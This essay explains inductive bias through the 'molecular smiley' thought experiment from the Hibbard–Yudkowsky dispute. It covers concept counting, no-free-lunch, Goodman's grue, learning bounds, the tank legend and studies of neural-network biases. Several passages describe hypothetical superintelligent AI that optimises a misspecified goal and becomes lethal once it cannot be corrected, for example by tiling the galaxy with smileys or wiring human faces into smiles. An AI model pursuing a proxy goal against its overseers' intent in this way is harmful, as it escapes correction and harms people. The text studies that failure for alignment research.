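# Inductive bias and human intent in learning the concept of a smile

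## The smile example and where it comes from

The smile example is a thought experiment about what a machine learns when people teach it a category by showing it cases. Someone labels photographs "smile" or "not a smile" and trains a computer system until it sorts them correctly. The system later receives an image unlike any of these, showing a microscopic smiley face built of molecules. Most people would immediately say that this is not a smile, particularly if they knew that a powerful machine was going to act on the answer. But the labeled photographs do not settle the question, because a rule that counts the molecular face as a smile and a rule that excludes it can both agree with every label.

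The example came out of an argument between Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky that ran on and off from 2003 to 2008. Hibbard worked on visualisation software at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an organisation concerned with the safety of very advanced AI. Hibbard had proposed that machines far more intelligent than people should take their values from a learned recogniser of human happiness. Yudkowsky thought such a machine would fill the galaxy with imitations of happy people.

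### Terms

Training a system on photographs that a person has marked is supervised learning. The learner receives examples with the right answers and adjusts itself until its answers match them. The answer attached to an example is its label, and the person who supplies it is the labeller.

The learner ends up with a concept, which in the technical sense is a rule that classifies every possible instance as positive (a smile) or negative (not a smile). The rule covers instances that nobody has seen or imagined, so any complete concept of a smile classifies the molecular smiley as one or the other. The intended concept is the rule the labeller would endorse, including for cases the labeller has not yet considered. The consistent concepts are all the rules that agree with every labelled example seen so far. If the labeller made no mistakes, the intended concept is one of them, but there are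 far too many others for any feasible number of examples to eliminate.

Many concepts fit the examples equally well, so the examples alone cannot determine which one a learner adopts. Inductive bias is whatever else makes the learner prefer one of these concepts to another. "Bias" is a neutral term here. A child who has seen three dogs and calls a fourth animal a dog also has an inductive bias, because without one she could recognise only the original three.

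A neural network is a learner made of many simple connected units, each of which combines the numbers it receives and passes on a number. Training gradually adjusts the strengths of the connections to reduce errors on the labelled examples. Because nobody writes down the resulting rule, an engineer may not know which concept a network has learned, even if it sorts every test photograph correctly.

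In reinforcement learning, the learner acts, receives a reward (a number that measures how good the result was), and shifts towards actions that bring more of it. It can change the world to increase its reward, whereas a learner that sorts photographs has no influence over which pictures it receives. This difference matters a good deal for the smile example.

Distribution shift is a difference between the kinds of cases a model is trained on and the kinds it is used on. Yudkowsky's 2008 blog post *Magical Categories* illustrates it with a story about the US Army. Researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It correctly sorted all of another 100 photographs they had kept back, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones,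 and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Their own test missed this because the photographs they kept back had the same pattern. Yudkowsky never found an original source for the story and allows that it may not be true, so it serves here only as an illustration.

### Hibbard's proposal of 2001

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) objected to rules like the novelist Isaac Asimov's three laws for robots, the first of which forbids them to harm human beings. He argued that laws are always ambiguous and need judgement to apply, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". Learning needs values, which reward some behaviours and discourage others, and in people these values are emotions. So he suggested that designers give intelligent machines an emotion instead of a law, namely unconditional love for all humans.

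He proposed to do this in two stages. People would first build relatively simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines learned into more complex machines as innate values, so that human happiness rewards the machine and human unhappiness penalises it. In the first stage the machines learn a concept, and in the second that concept becomes a fixed reward. Wherever the learned concept differs from the intended one, the more capable machine pursues the learned one.

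The word "smile" does not occur in the text. It became shorthand in the later dispute and makes the proposal sound cruder than it was. Hibbard also wanted machines to predict future happiness and to value those predictions, and he mentioned health and wealth as further measures. He warned against reducing everything to one number such as average happiness, since a machine could raise the average through the deaths of unhappy people. His model was a mother who values each of her children and puts her energy where it is needed. He thought it very dangerous to give the machines any values in their own interests. He did not offer an algorithm for the recogniser or explain how anyone would check what it had learned.

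Sources differ on what kind of publication this was. Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, says that it appeared in a peer-reviewed journal and that he is therefore not attacking a straw man; two years earlier he had called it a peer-reviewed AI journal. Hibbard calls the piece a column in its first sentence and a summary of a book draft a few lines later. The web page for that draft, Hibbard's *Götterdämmerung* (2001), lists the piece as a 2,500-word summary in a "VisFiles column". VisFiles was his regular slot in *Computer Graphics*, the periodical of the Association for Computing Machinery's graphics group. In *Goodbye*, his farewell to VisFiles readers, Hibbard (2003) counts the February 2001 piece among his columns. Most readers would not consider a columnist's three-page summary of his own book, in a graphics periodical, a peer-reviewed article in an AI journal, although a reviewer could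 have seen the text.

The correction doesn't affect Yudkowsky's argument, which depends on the proposal and not on where it appeared. It does weaken his complaint that Hibbard had shown no algorithm free of the problem, because nobody expects an algorithm in a column of that length. Hibbard also developed the idea into a book, *Super-Intelligent Machines*, which Kluwer published.

### The dispute, 2003 to 2008

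The smiley face example had a predecessor in a proposal for regulating AI. In May 2003 Hibbard published a critique of the Singularity Institute's guidelines on Friendly AI (the institute's term for AI that stays benevolent), faulting the institute for neglecting politics. In the argument that followed on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent machines, Yudkowsky challenged him to name one specific, enforceable regulation that would help. On 29 May, in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) proposed that any learning machine above a certain computing speed (he guessed 10^15 operations per second) be required to have human happiness as its only initial reinforcement value. An algorithm produced by supervised learning would supply that value, recognising happiness in faces, voices and body language "as trained by human behavior experts".

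Yudkowsky (2003) replied about an hour and a half later. Hibbard's answer of 30 May quotes his objection that a definition of this kind "gets satisfied by quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins", and also by a pleasure drug. Yudkowsky added that the system would appear to work until it could physically replace people with mannequins. Hibbard answered that an intelligent mind builds a model of the world rather than simply reacting to stimuli, and that in this model happiness would come to mean a loving family, adequate food and shelter, freedom, friends and meaningful work. He wrote that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice was one of his own simple values, but that nothing in his model of the world suggested replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. He also complained that Yudkowsky's argument would count against any definition of values grounded in things a machine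 can observe.

Three years later, the example had changed from mannequins to smiley faces. Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* and asked for reports of gross mistakes. In it he quoted Hibbard's 2001 passage, told the tank story, and asked whether a network trained on smiling human faces would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class. He also asked whether the galaxy would end up "tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces" if a superintelligence had such a network for its values.

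The new version is easier to remember than the old one but weaker in one respect. A smiley hardly resembles the training examples, while a mannequin with a lifelike face and a recorded laugh resembles them closely, so a critic could reply that any decent recogniser would reject the smiley. Yudkowsky seems to have noticed this, since in 2008 he mentioned "a very realistic tiny sculpture of a human face" as an alternative.

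Hibbard (2006) objected in *Re: Two draft papers*, an email of 5 June, that he had never proposed using neural networks like the army's. He also argued that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions more accurately than people do and would not be fooled by molecular smileys, and that his 2004 paper had already replaced hard-wired recognition with recognition that people keep correcting. Yudkowsky replied on 6 June 2006 that he had singled out Hibbard because the book's editors wanted him to quote specific people, and that he thought it unfair to hold emails written in half an hour to the standard of a journal article. He held that the army's network was only a vivid example of a general problem in supervised learning. He rejected the idea that a clever machine would notice the mistake and report it: "The AI *is* the code." He argued that while the machine is weak it cannot make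 molecular smileys, so nobody gets the chance to label one "not a smile", and that once it can make them, it is too late to correct it. He also offered to link to Hibbard's rebuttal in a footnote.

The exchange went on for another nine days. On 7 June 2006, Hibbard (2006) asked Yudkowsky whether he was claiming that reinforcement learning must fail at intelligence, or that it could succeed at intelligence but must then fail at friendliness. He also withdrew the hard-wiring proposal, though he was not certain that it would inevitably end badly. Yudkowsky replied on 12 June that he thought Hibbard had merged two abilities. A superintelligence could certainly tell a molecular smiley from a human face, which he considered trivial. Classifying the two the way people want is a different task, and he argued that the pictures alone contain too little information for it. He suggested replacing Hibbard's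 phrase "recognize as accurately as any human" with a statement that the machine would classify in the same way humans do. On 15 June, Hibbard agreed that this wording was better but did not think it hurt his case. He argued that humans agree very widely on what counts as human, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn their classifications if it were rewarded for agreeing with them.

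The same email shows that Hibbard and Yudkowsky understood "supervised learning" differently. Hibbard had meant learning from rewards given by outside trainers, and did not specify an algorithm, while Yudkowsky took the phrase in its ordinary sense. This probably made their correspondence more heated.

Hibbard put the emails on a web page, where he stated his objection most sharply in *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006). He argued that Yudkowsky's scenario makes contradictory assumptions, since its machine is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley from a human face. He also accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to reason. In the draft of 31 August, Yudkowsky (2006) thanked Hibbard and others for their comments. Oxford University Press published the book in 2008, with the chapter titled *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in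 global risk*.

*Magical Categories*, which Yudkowsky posted on 24 August 2008, reworks his email of 12 June into a long answer to Hibbard's sentence about discriminations "that are trivial to current humans". The negative training examples in the email were dogs, cats, boats and a car, but half of those in the post are frowns, which is closer to what Hibbard's recogniser would have had to learn. Most later readers know the example from this post, where Hibbard appears mainly as the man who made the mistake.

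Yudkowsky claims that labels determine what counts as a smile only for cases like those the labeller has seen. For other cases, the answer depends on the learner's inductive bias, which may not match the labeller's intent, and greater intelligence alone does not correct the mismatch. A system that acts on the learned concept can therefore behave well for years and then become lethal once it can produce cases that nobody labelled.

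Hibbard claims that classifying things as people do is part of intelligence, so a machine able to outwit humanity would be able to do it. In his view, people agree broadly enough about what is human, and what a happy life looks like, for a machine to learn that consensus. He argues that an example based on a recogniser any engineer could improve shows only that a bad implementation would fail.

### Three questions in one example

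Hibbard and Yudkowsky often talked past each other, partly because the galaxy of smileys combines three questions that need different evidence.

One of them concerns where the learned boundary between positive and negative cases falls, and whether the molecular smiley is inside it. This question is about learning alone. A photo-album program that files a molecular smiley under "smiles" has drawn the boundary in the wrong place, but the only consequence is a misfiled picture. Researchers can investigate the question by training real systems on ambiguous examples and testing them on new ones. Hibbard's charge of contradiction and Yudkowsky's distinction between telling apart and classifying both concern this question.

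Identifying smiles perfectly would not settle whether they are the right thing to want. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky grants Hibbard a machine whose concept covers exactly the facial expressions that Hibbard would call smiles. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing its programmers. Once it is strong, it can take people's faces, wire them into permanent smiles and make copies. The machine classifies all of these faces correctly, but the assumption that smiles stand for something people care about has failed. In June 2006 Robin Lee Powell, another member of the SL4 list, raised a similar objection to happiness as a goal, arguing that a machine that wanted people happy could find their pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Powell said he would not do this himself because he cared about what people say they want, whereas Hibbard's machine cared only about making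 them happy. Hibbard (2006) replied that neither most people nor the machine would recognise such a life as one of long-term satisfaction. He added that what people say is an important part of how they express their emotions, and that the machine would recognise this too.

Errors in a learned boundary matter more under strong optimisation, which means searching for whatever scores highest and then bringing it about. An error that affects one picture in a billion hardly matters in a machine that only sorts the pictures it is given, but a machine with a goal chooses which cases will exist. If part of the positive region contains things that are easy to make in enormous numbers, the machine has a reason to make them, however rarely they appeared before. Yudkowsky had this in mind when he wrote to Hibbard that a programmer's frantic frowns would be outweighed by a vast number of molecular smileys.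 A machine could seem safe for years and then become dangerous without any change in the concept it had learned.

The molecular smileys and mannequins in the correspondence require both strong optimisation and a learned concept of "smile" whose boundary is in the wrong place. The wired faces also require strong optimisation, but there the boundary is exactly where Hibbard wanted it and the goal is poorly chosen. So if Hibbard is right that a superintelligence would never mistake a smiley for a smile, his point addresses the mannequin case, but he still needs a separate answer for the wired faces.

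## Why labelled examples leave the new case undecided

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky presents the smile example as two lists. The first is the training data, with three smiles marked positive and eight items marked negative: four frowns, two cats, a boat and a car. The second has eleven unlabelled items that the machine encounters after becoming a superintelligence: one more smile, two frowns, two cats, two galaxies, two nanofactories (factories that build things molecule by molecule) and two molecular smileys.

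He then sorts the second list in two ways. In one, only the new smile is positive, and in the other, the two molecular smileys are positive too. The two versions agree on nine of the eleven new items and on all eleven old ones, so the training labels give no reason to prefer one over the other.

There are far more than two versions. If the learner may adopt any rule, each new item can be positive or negative regardless of the old labels, which gives 2^11 = 2,048 possible labellings. Both smileys are smiles in 512 of them, neither is in another 512, and only one is in the remaining 1,024. Most of the 2,048 are absurd, such as one that accepts the galaxies and a cat but rejects the new smile. People discard such labellings without noticing, but they do so using knowledge that the eleven training labels don't contain.

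### Counting the concepts

The numbers are much larger for real images. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65536 possible images, a number with 19,729 digits. A concept assigns yes or no to each image, so there are 2^(2^65536) possible concepts, the count Yudkowsky gives.

Each labelled image rules out exactly half of the remaining concepts. Every concept can be paired with one that differs from it only on that image, and the label rules out one of the two. The remaining concepts can be paired in the same way for any unlabelled image, so half of them classify it as a smile and half don't, whether the learner has seen a hundred labels or a trillion. A learner that weighted every concept equally would have to see every possible image before it could settle on one concept. Yudkowsky concludes that supervised learning is "almost entirely a matter of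 inductive bias".

The count includes a vast number of concepts that no practical learner would adopt, so it does not measure how likely a real system is to misclassify the molecular smiley.

### A case with eight kinds of object

We can list every possibility in a smaller example. Suppose the learner describes each object by three yes/no attributes: whether it is human, whether it has an upward-curved mouth, and whether it is larger than a millimetre. That gives eight kinds of object and 2^8 = 256 possible concepts. The training data include three of these kinds: smiling humans, labelled positive, and frowning humans and large non-human things with no curved mouth (such as cars and boats), both labelled negative.

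The other five kinds have no label, so 2^5 = 32 concepts fit the data. Half of them include the molecular smiley as a smile.

Now suppose the learner can only use rules that join attributes with "and". It starts with 28 such rules, including one that rejects everything, and four of them fit the training data. The table shows how each of the four classifies the eight kinds.

| Kind of object | Training label | Curved mouth | Curved mouth and human | Curved mouth and over 1 mm | All three |
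|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling human | positive | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Frowning human | negative | no | no | no | no |
| Large non-human, no curved mouth | negative | no | no | no | no |
| Large non-human, curved mouth (a smiling mannequin) | none | yes | no | yes | no |
| Tiny non-human, curved mouth (the molecular smiley) | none | yes | no | no | no |
| Tiny human, curved mouth | none | yes | yes | no | no |
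| Tiny human, no curved mouth | none | no | no | no | no |
| Tiny non-human, no curved mouth | none | no | no | no | no |

The shortest rule, "curved mouth", accepts the molecular smiley, and the most specific one rejects it. A learner could reasonably prefer either. Short rules are easy to use and tend to carry over to new cases, while specific rules keep the learner close to what it has seen. Preferring the most specific rule gives the answer most people want here, but it gives wrong answers in other cases. If all the smiling people in the training photographs were adults and the learner also recorded age, its most specific rule would reject a smiling baby.

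Three of the four rules reject the smiley, but this majority should not decide the case, because it depends on which attributes somebody chose to list. If the list also included "has blood", which is true of smiling humans and false of cars and smileys, seven of the eight resulting rules would reject the smiley.

A single photograph of a smiling shop mannequin, labelled negative, would leave only the two rules that mention "human", and both reject the molecular smiley. This result depends partly on the restriction to rules built with "and". If all 256 concepts had been available at the start, the same photograph would leave sixteen, and eight of those would still accept the smiley.

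The example is also easier than the problem in practice, because the learner is given the attribute "human". A system that receives pixels has to construct something like that attribute itself, and it may construct something else that coincides with "human" in every photograph.

### More photographs of the same kinds

It is tempting to think that a very large number of ordinary photographs would eventually settle the matter. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change probabilities, shows why it would not. For any two concepts A and B,

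P(A | data) / P(B | data) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(data | A) / P(data | B)].

The left side is the odds between the two concepts after seeing the data, and the first factor on the right is the odds before seeing it. The last factor compares how well the two concepts predicted the labels.

Let A be "curved mouth" and B be "curved mouth and human". They predict the same label for every smiling person, frowning person, car and boat, so the likelihood ratio between them stays at 1 however many photographs the learner sees. Suppose the learner begins with a probability of 0.20 for A, 0.05 for B and 0.75 for rules that the photographs will contradict. Once those rules are eliminated, A has 0.80 and B has 0.20, so the odds between them are still four to one. The learner's confidence in A, which accepts molecular smileys, has risen fourfold, although no photograph favoured A over B.

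Occasional labelling mistakes don't change this, as long as they are equally likely under both concepts. The calculation assumes that the labeller's choice of which pictures to show carries no information about the concept, though a more sophisticated learner could drop that assumption.

### Why a learner needs a bias

With all 256 concepts available in the small example, those that fit the training labels were evenly split on every kind of object the learner had not seen, so it could only repeat the labels it had been given. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that this is true of any unbiased learner. His definition of bias, which Gordon and desJardins quote, includes both a limit on which rules the learner can express and a preference for short rules.

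*Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*, an earlier post by Yudkowsky, uses an example from Mitchell's textbook to show how much limiting the allowed concepts can narrow a learner's search. The learner has to work out which days are good for tennis from the sky (sunny, cloudy or rainy), temperature, humidity and wind, where the last three have two values each. There are 24 kinds of day and therefore 2^24 = 16,777,216 concepts. If the learner can only fix some attributes and leave the others open, as in "warm and humid", it has 109 concepts to consider. The difference grows quickly with the number of attributes. With forty yes/no attributes, the restricted learner needs about 64 examples if each one eliminates half of the remaining concepts. An unrestricted learner would need to see every possible case, of which there are more than a trillion.

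Restricting a learner's language also makes some concepts impossible to learn. The restricted tennis learner can never learn "sunny or warm", because its language cannot express that concept. In the smile example, a learner may therefore choose the wrong concept from those available to it, or the intended concept may be unavailable.

### No free lunch

David Wolpert's "no-free-lunch" theorems generalize the tie to learning methods. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give an example in which someone predicts on each of three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the days before. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction strategies. Each strategy makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. Someone who expects tomorrow's oatmeal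 to resemble today's therefore does no better across the eight histories than someone who expects the opposite.

The same holds for the table of smiles. Whatever answers a learner gives for the five unseen kinds, all five are right under one of the 32 concepts that fit the labelled examples, and all five are wrong under another. Averaged over the 32 concepts, half of the learner's answers are wrong.

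Wolpert took his results to mean that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) applies this even to cross-validation, the common practice of comparing several methods on data held back from training and keeping the best. By his measure, cross-validation has no advantage over "anti-cross-validation", which keeps the worst.

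The theorems depend on an average that gives equal weight to every possible way of labelling the unseen cases. Sterkenburg and Grünwald recount that Rao and other critics objected to this in 1995. The critics pointed out that equal weighting amounts to assuming a random universe where learning is impossible, since the next label is always a coin toss regardless of what came before. Wolpert answered that nobody can justify a different weighting in advance. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that he has not justified his own, and that it is far from clear what it would mean to assign objective probabilities to possible learning situations. Their reply seems right, so the theorems give no reason to think sensible learning methods are worthless.

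A weaker result holds without the average, and it is enough for the smile example. Any method that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another method does well. Two people might give identical labels to identical photographs, though one wants a recogniser of human happiness and the other wants to search an art collection for smiling faces. The second person would want the Mona Lisa to count, as Yudkowsky remarks, even though she is only paint. A learner that receives only the photographs and labels must give both people the same concept, so at least one of them gets the wrong one. It can do better only if it also has information about who is asking.

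Wolpert's later paper, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), describes the general result in terms of alignment, meaning that how well a learner generalises depends on how closely its guesses match the rules that are actually likely given the training data. For smiles, the correct rule is whatever the labeller intended, so a bias that is excellent for learning physics or tennis can be poor for learning what counts as a smile.

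### Emeralds and grue

Most people would probably first suggest a bias towards simple rules. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a problem for this bias, which he called the new riddle of induction. He invented the word "grue" for anything that is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before that date. All the emeralds examined so far are green, and since the date has not arrived, they are all grue too. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they predict different colours for emeralds first examined after the date.

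David Hume asked, two centuries before Goodman, what justifies any belief about the future based on the past. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) emphasises that Goodman accepted there was no such justification. He asked instead why people regard the green rule as a legitimate conjecture (in his word, "projectible") and the grue rule as illegitimate, when the same observations support both.

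Goodman held that simplicity depends on language, so grue isn't inherently more complicated than green just because its definition mentions a date. Scott Aaronson's essay *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) presents his argument. Suppose someone grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen", where bleen things are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. To that person, "green" is the complicated word, because green things are grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise. Aaronson isn't very worried by this. He thinks people who define their basic concepts "against the grain of the world" should expect clumsy descriptions and wrong predictions, though he doesn't claim that the theory of computation solves the riddle.

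Humans find green natural and grue bizarre, and *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that this is because recognising green things was useful to our ancestors. An artificial neural network does not share this evolutionary history, so we need experiments to find out which of its inductive biases resemble ours.

The molecular smiley is a harder case than the emeralds for two reasons. First, a learner that uses ordinary English words and prefers short rules will get emeralds right, but in the table above the short rule is "curved mouth", which is wrong. Second, anyone who doubts the prediction about emeralds can wait for the date and look at one, but nobody can tell from examining a molecular smiley whether the labeller wanted it to count.

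### What the examples do guarantee

With so many ways to go wrong, it may seem surprising that learning from examples works at all. It often works very well, and a standard theorem of learning theory explains why. Let H be a finite set of rules that contains the correct one. Let ε be the error rate someone is willing to tolerate, and δ the acceptable chance that an unlucky sample leads to a worse rule. The learner draws m labelled examples at random and picks any rule in H that fits them all. If

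m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)),

where |H| is the number of rules, then with probability at least 1 − δ the chosen rule has an error rate no higher than ε on new cases from the same source.

In the proof, a rule is bad if its error rate is above ε. A bad rule agrees with one random example with probability less than 1 − ε, so it agrees with all m of them with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most exp(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that at least one of them agrees with all m examples is less than |H| × exp(−εm). Setting that quantity equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

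For a million rules, an error rate of 1% and a 5% chance of bad luck, m is 100 × (13.8 + 3.0), or about 1,680 examples. Doubling the number of rules adds only about 69 more. Restricting the rules therefore helps a great deal, as it did in the tennis example. Without any restriction the theorem is useless, because for all 2^(2^65536) concepts the formula requires more examples than there are images, which fits the earlier count.

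The guarantee applies only to cases from the same source as the training examples, and it weights each error by how often the case comes up there. Molecular smileys never come up in photographs of people, cats and cars, so a rule could misclassify every molecular smiley and still have an error rate of zero. Wolpert made the related point that a large training set, few errors on it and a fairly inflexible class of rules do not together ensure a low error rate on cases outside that set.

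Yudkowsky overstates the problem when he writes that past success carries no statistical guarantee if the training problems and the real ones have "the slightest difference in context". Suppose that no kind of case is more than twice as common in use as it was in training. Then a rule with an error rate of 1% on the training source has an error rate of at most 2% in use, because each of its mistakes can become at most twice as frequent. The guarantee fails when use includes cases that were absent from training or extremely rare there, because no such multiple then limits the error rate. His conclusion holds for the molecular smiley, which is a new kind of case.

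### The tank story

The network in Yudkowsky's tank story would have failed in this way, because clouds were correlated with tanks in the researchers' photographs but not in the Pentagon's.

The story is probably untrue. The essayist Gwern, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected versions going back to the early 1990s and could not find an original source for any. The versions differ on nearly every detail. In some the network had to tell American tanks from Russian ones, and in others it had to find tanks among trees. The tanks were in sunshine in some and under cloud in others, and in Marvin Minsky's version the giveaway was a difference in how two rolls of film had been developed. One person remembered hearing the story told about pigeons in 1984. A separate search, described in *Detecting Tanks*, found a widely used image collection that looked like a possible origin, but the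 story was already in print in 1992, which ruled it out.

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, two well-known critics of AI, wrote that 1992 version and called the story a legend. Hubert Dreyfus repeated it in a book the same year without calling it a legend. The brothers also made a point that closely fits the smile example. When a network gives an unexpected answer, they wrote, one could say that it has failed to generalise, or equally that it has "all along been acting on a different definition".

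There may be a real event behind the legend. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin told Yudkowsky by email that he had attended a talk about half a century earlier on a network that detected tanks. He had pointed out there that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without on a cloudy day, so the network might have learned only to tell bright from dim. Gwern thinks that people retold this suggestion until it became a finding. He suspects that the talk concerned a project by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall at Philco-Ford, which looked for tanks in aerial photographs in 1962 and 1963. Kanal later recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. The group also removed differences in overall brightness when it prepared the images, so if this was the project, the group had dealt with the fault that the legend describes.

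Similar mistakes do happen. Gwern quotes the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich, whose students photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. The bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day. The classifier seemed surprisingly good until an analysis showed that it was using the bubbles rather than the insects. In a competition to identify fish, a network could predict the species from the boat the photograph was taken on.

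Failures of this kind are usually less complete than the one in the story. When Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a classifier to recognise cars in one collection of images and tested it on another, its accuracy fell from 57% to 36%, a serious but partial loss. The classifier was an older kind of learner, not a neural network. Gwern also argues that modern image networks are unlikely to repeat the exact mistake with the tanks, because engineers usually start with a network already trained on a huge variety of images and randomly vary the brightness of the training pictures.

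Leask, Armstrong and Gorman nevertheless reproduced the failure in the tank story in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*. They worked at Aligned AI, a company that sells methods for dealing with this problem. They took CLIP, an image model that had already learned from a large number of pictures, and trained it further on pictures of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days. The model separated the training images perfectly, but it failed to separate new images in which brightness and tanks were less closely linked. Among 30 randomly chosen pictures, the half that it rated most tank-like contained more pictures without tanks than with them. The company chose the biased pictures deliberately and published few technical details. The experiment is good evidence that a modern network can fail like the one in the story, even after learning from a wide range of images, but it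 doesn't show how often this would happen by accident.

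## What decides the new case in trained neural networks

In the tank experiment, a rule about brightness and a rule about tanks fitted the labels equally well. Nobody told the CLIP model to use brightness, but something in the network or its training led it to do so. Engineers rarely choose an inductive bias like this on purpose. It usually results from decisions they make for other reasons, such as speed, cost or accuracy on ordinary test images.

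### Where the bias comes from

Some of the bias comes from the architecture, which is how a network's units connect and what operations they perform. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, changed one part of the transformer, the design behind most language models. Units in a transformer apply a simple formula, the activation function, to their input before passing the result on. The researchers tuned the formula's shape on one kind of text, froze it, and trained new models from scratch with it. Only 128 numbers carried over from the tuning. Formulas tuned on a dataset improved learning on that dataset in all seven cases, but formulas tuned on mathematics questions made models worse than standard ones at ordinary language and code. The study covered more than 6,000 models, all very small by current standards, and measured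 how well they predicted text. It shows that architecture affects what a network learns easily, but it does not show how a network resolves ambiguous labels.

The optimiser is the procedure that adjusts the connection strengths during training. Stochastic gradient descent moves all of them a little in the direction that reduces the errors fastest. Adam, the usual choice today, also gives each connection its own step size. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares Adam with plain gradient descent on small networks that had to separate clusters of points. Gradient descent produced a straight boundary, while Adam produced a bent one that was closer to the best possible boundary.

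Training from scratch starts with random connection strengths, and a different random start can lead to a different rule. Teney and colleagues attribute part of their improvement to this starting state, because their tuned networks contained more small sub-networks suited to the task before any training.

Few engineers train a network from random values. Most start with one that has already learned from a huge collection of examples and fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on their own, much smaller set. The earlier examples can strongly influence the result. A 2023 comparison of 89 image models found that they tended to have the same biases for the same classes, and that reliance on misleading cues depended far more on a model's training data than on its training method.

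For models that read instructions, the wording of the task also matters. A model asked "Is this person smiling?" can use what it has learned about those words, while a network that sorts photographs into two numbered bins has no information that one of the bins is called "smile".

### Simplicity bias

Around 2020, many researchers attributed the success of neural networks to a preference for simple rules, but they were often vague about what "simple" meant. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) defined one feature as simpler than another if a boundary using that feature alone needs fewer straight pieces to separate the two classes.

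In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 50,000 images that each joined two pictures, one above the other. One class paired a handwritten zero with a car, and the other paired a handwritten one with a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class, but telling a zero from a one is much easier than telling a car from a truck. When the researchers shuffled the digits in the test images so that they no longer matched the class, performance fell to chance. Shuffling the vehicles instead did not change performance, which showed that the network had ignored them completely.

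On artificial data, networks relied on the simplest feature even when it was less reliable than the complex ones. Neither combining several networks nor training on deliberately altered examples solved the problem. The researchers only conjectured that networks behave this way on natural datasets. They also report the same bias across several optimisers, while *The Rich and the Simple* finds that networks trained with Adam are less prone to it. The two studies used different data, so both results could be right, but the strength of the bias depends on the circumstances.

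A smile classifier with this bias would use the curve of the mouth and ignore whether the mouth belonged to a person. This resembles the shortest rule in the table of eight objects, but that rule is simple because "curved mouth" is short in English, whereas Shah and colleagues measure how simple the boundary is in the data the network receives. A mouth seen from different angles and in different light may not be simple in pixels.

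Simplicity bias in training does not guarantee that a trained language model will favor simple explanations when it reasons in words. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, gave seven models, including GPT-5.4, puzzles about invented creatures and asked for hypotheses that would explain the observations. If "all rodents are mammals" would explain everything, an answer that lists rats and squirrels separately as mammals is valid but scores lower. The models were right more than 80% of the time on the easiest puzzles with a single missing fact. On harder ones, they often gave hypotheses that explained the observations but were not the simplest. So a language model asked for the rule behind a set of smile labels may well miss the simplest one.

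### Texture and shape in image networks

The best-known evidence about how image networks extend their categories comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). The researchers tested convolutional networks (CNNs), which build up their answer from small patches of the image. The networks had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while ResNet-50, a standard network, chose it 22.1% of the time.

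The researchers then repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer identified the object. After training on these pictures, the same architecture, ResNet-50, classified by shape rather than texture 81% of the time. Both versions could recognise ordinary photographs, and they differed most clearly on images whose shape and texture came from different objects.

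Later work found that newer networks rely more on shape and that the original test had serious flaws. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) reports that vision transformers, which can compare distant parts of an image directly, classified images by shape more often than traditional convolutional networks did. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) found that several of the recent models it tested still represented which regions of an image belong to an object and which to the background when the textures were randomised.

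Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the original finding, even for older networks, in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the combined images spread the texture over the background as well as the object, which gave texture an advantage. The people in the experiment had also answered by clicking on outline icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

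Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time from images. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture. When they cut the image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. A ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe kept 62% on the shuffled images. The network with basic training therefore depended mainly on local shape, and modern training greatly reduced that dependence. Models for medical images depended more on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images depended more on texture.

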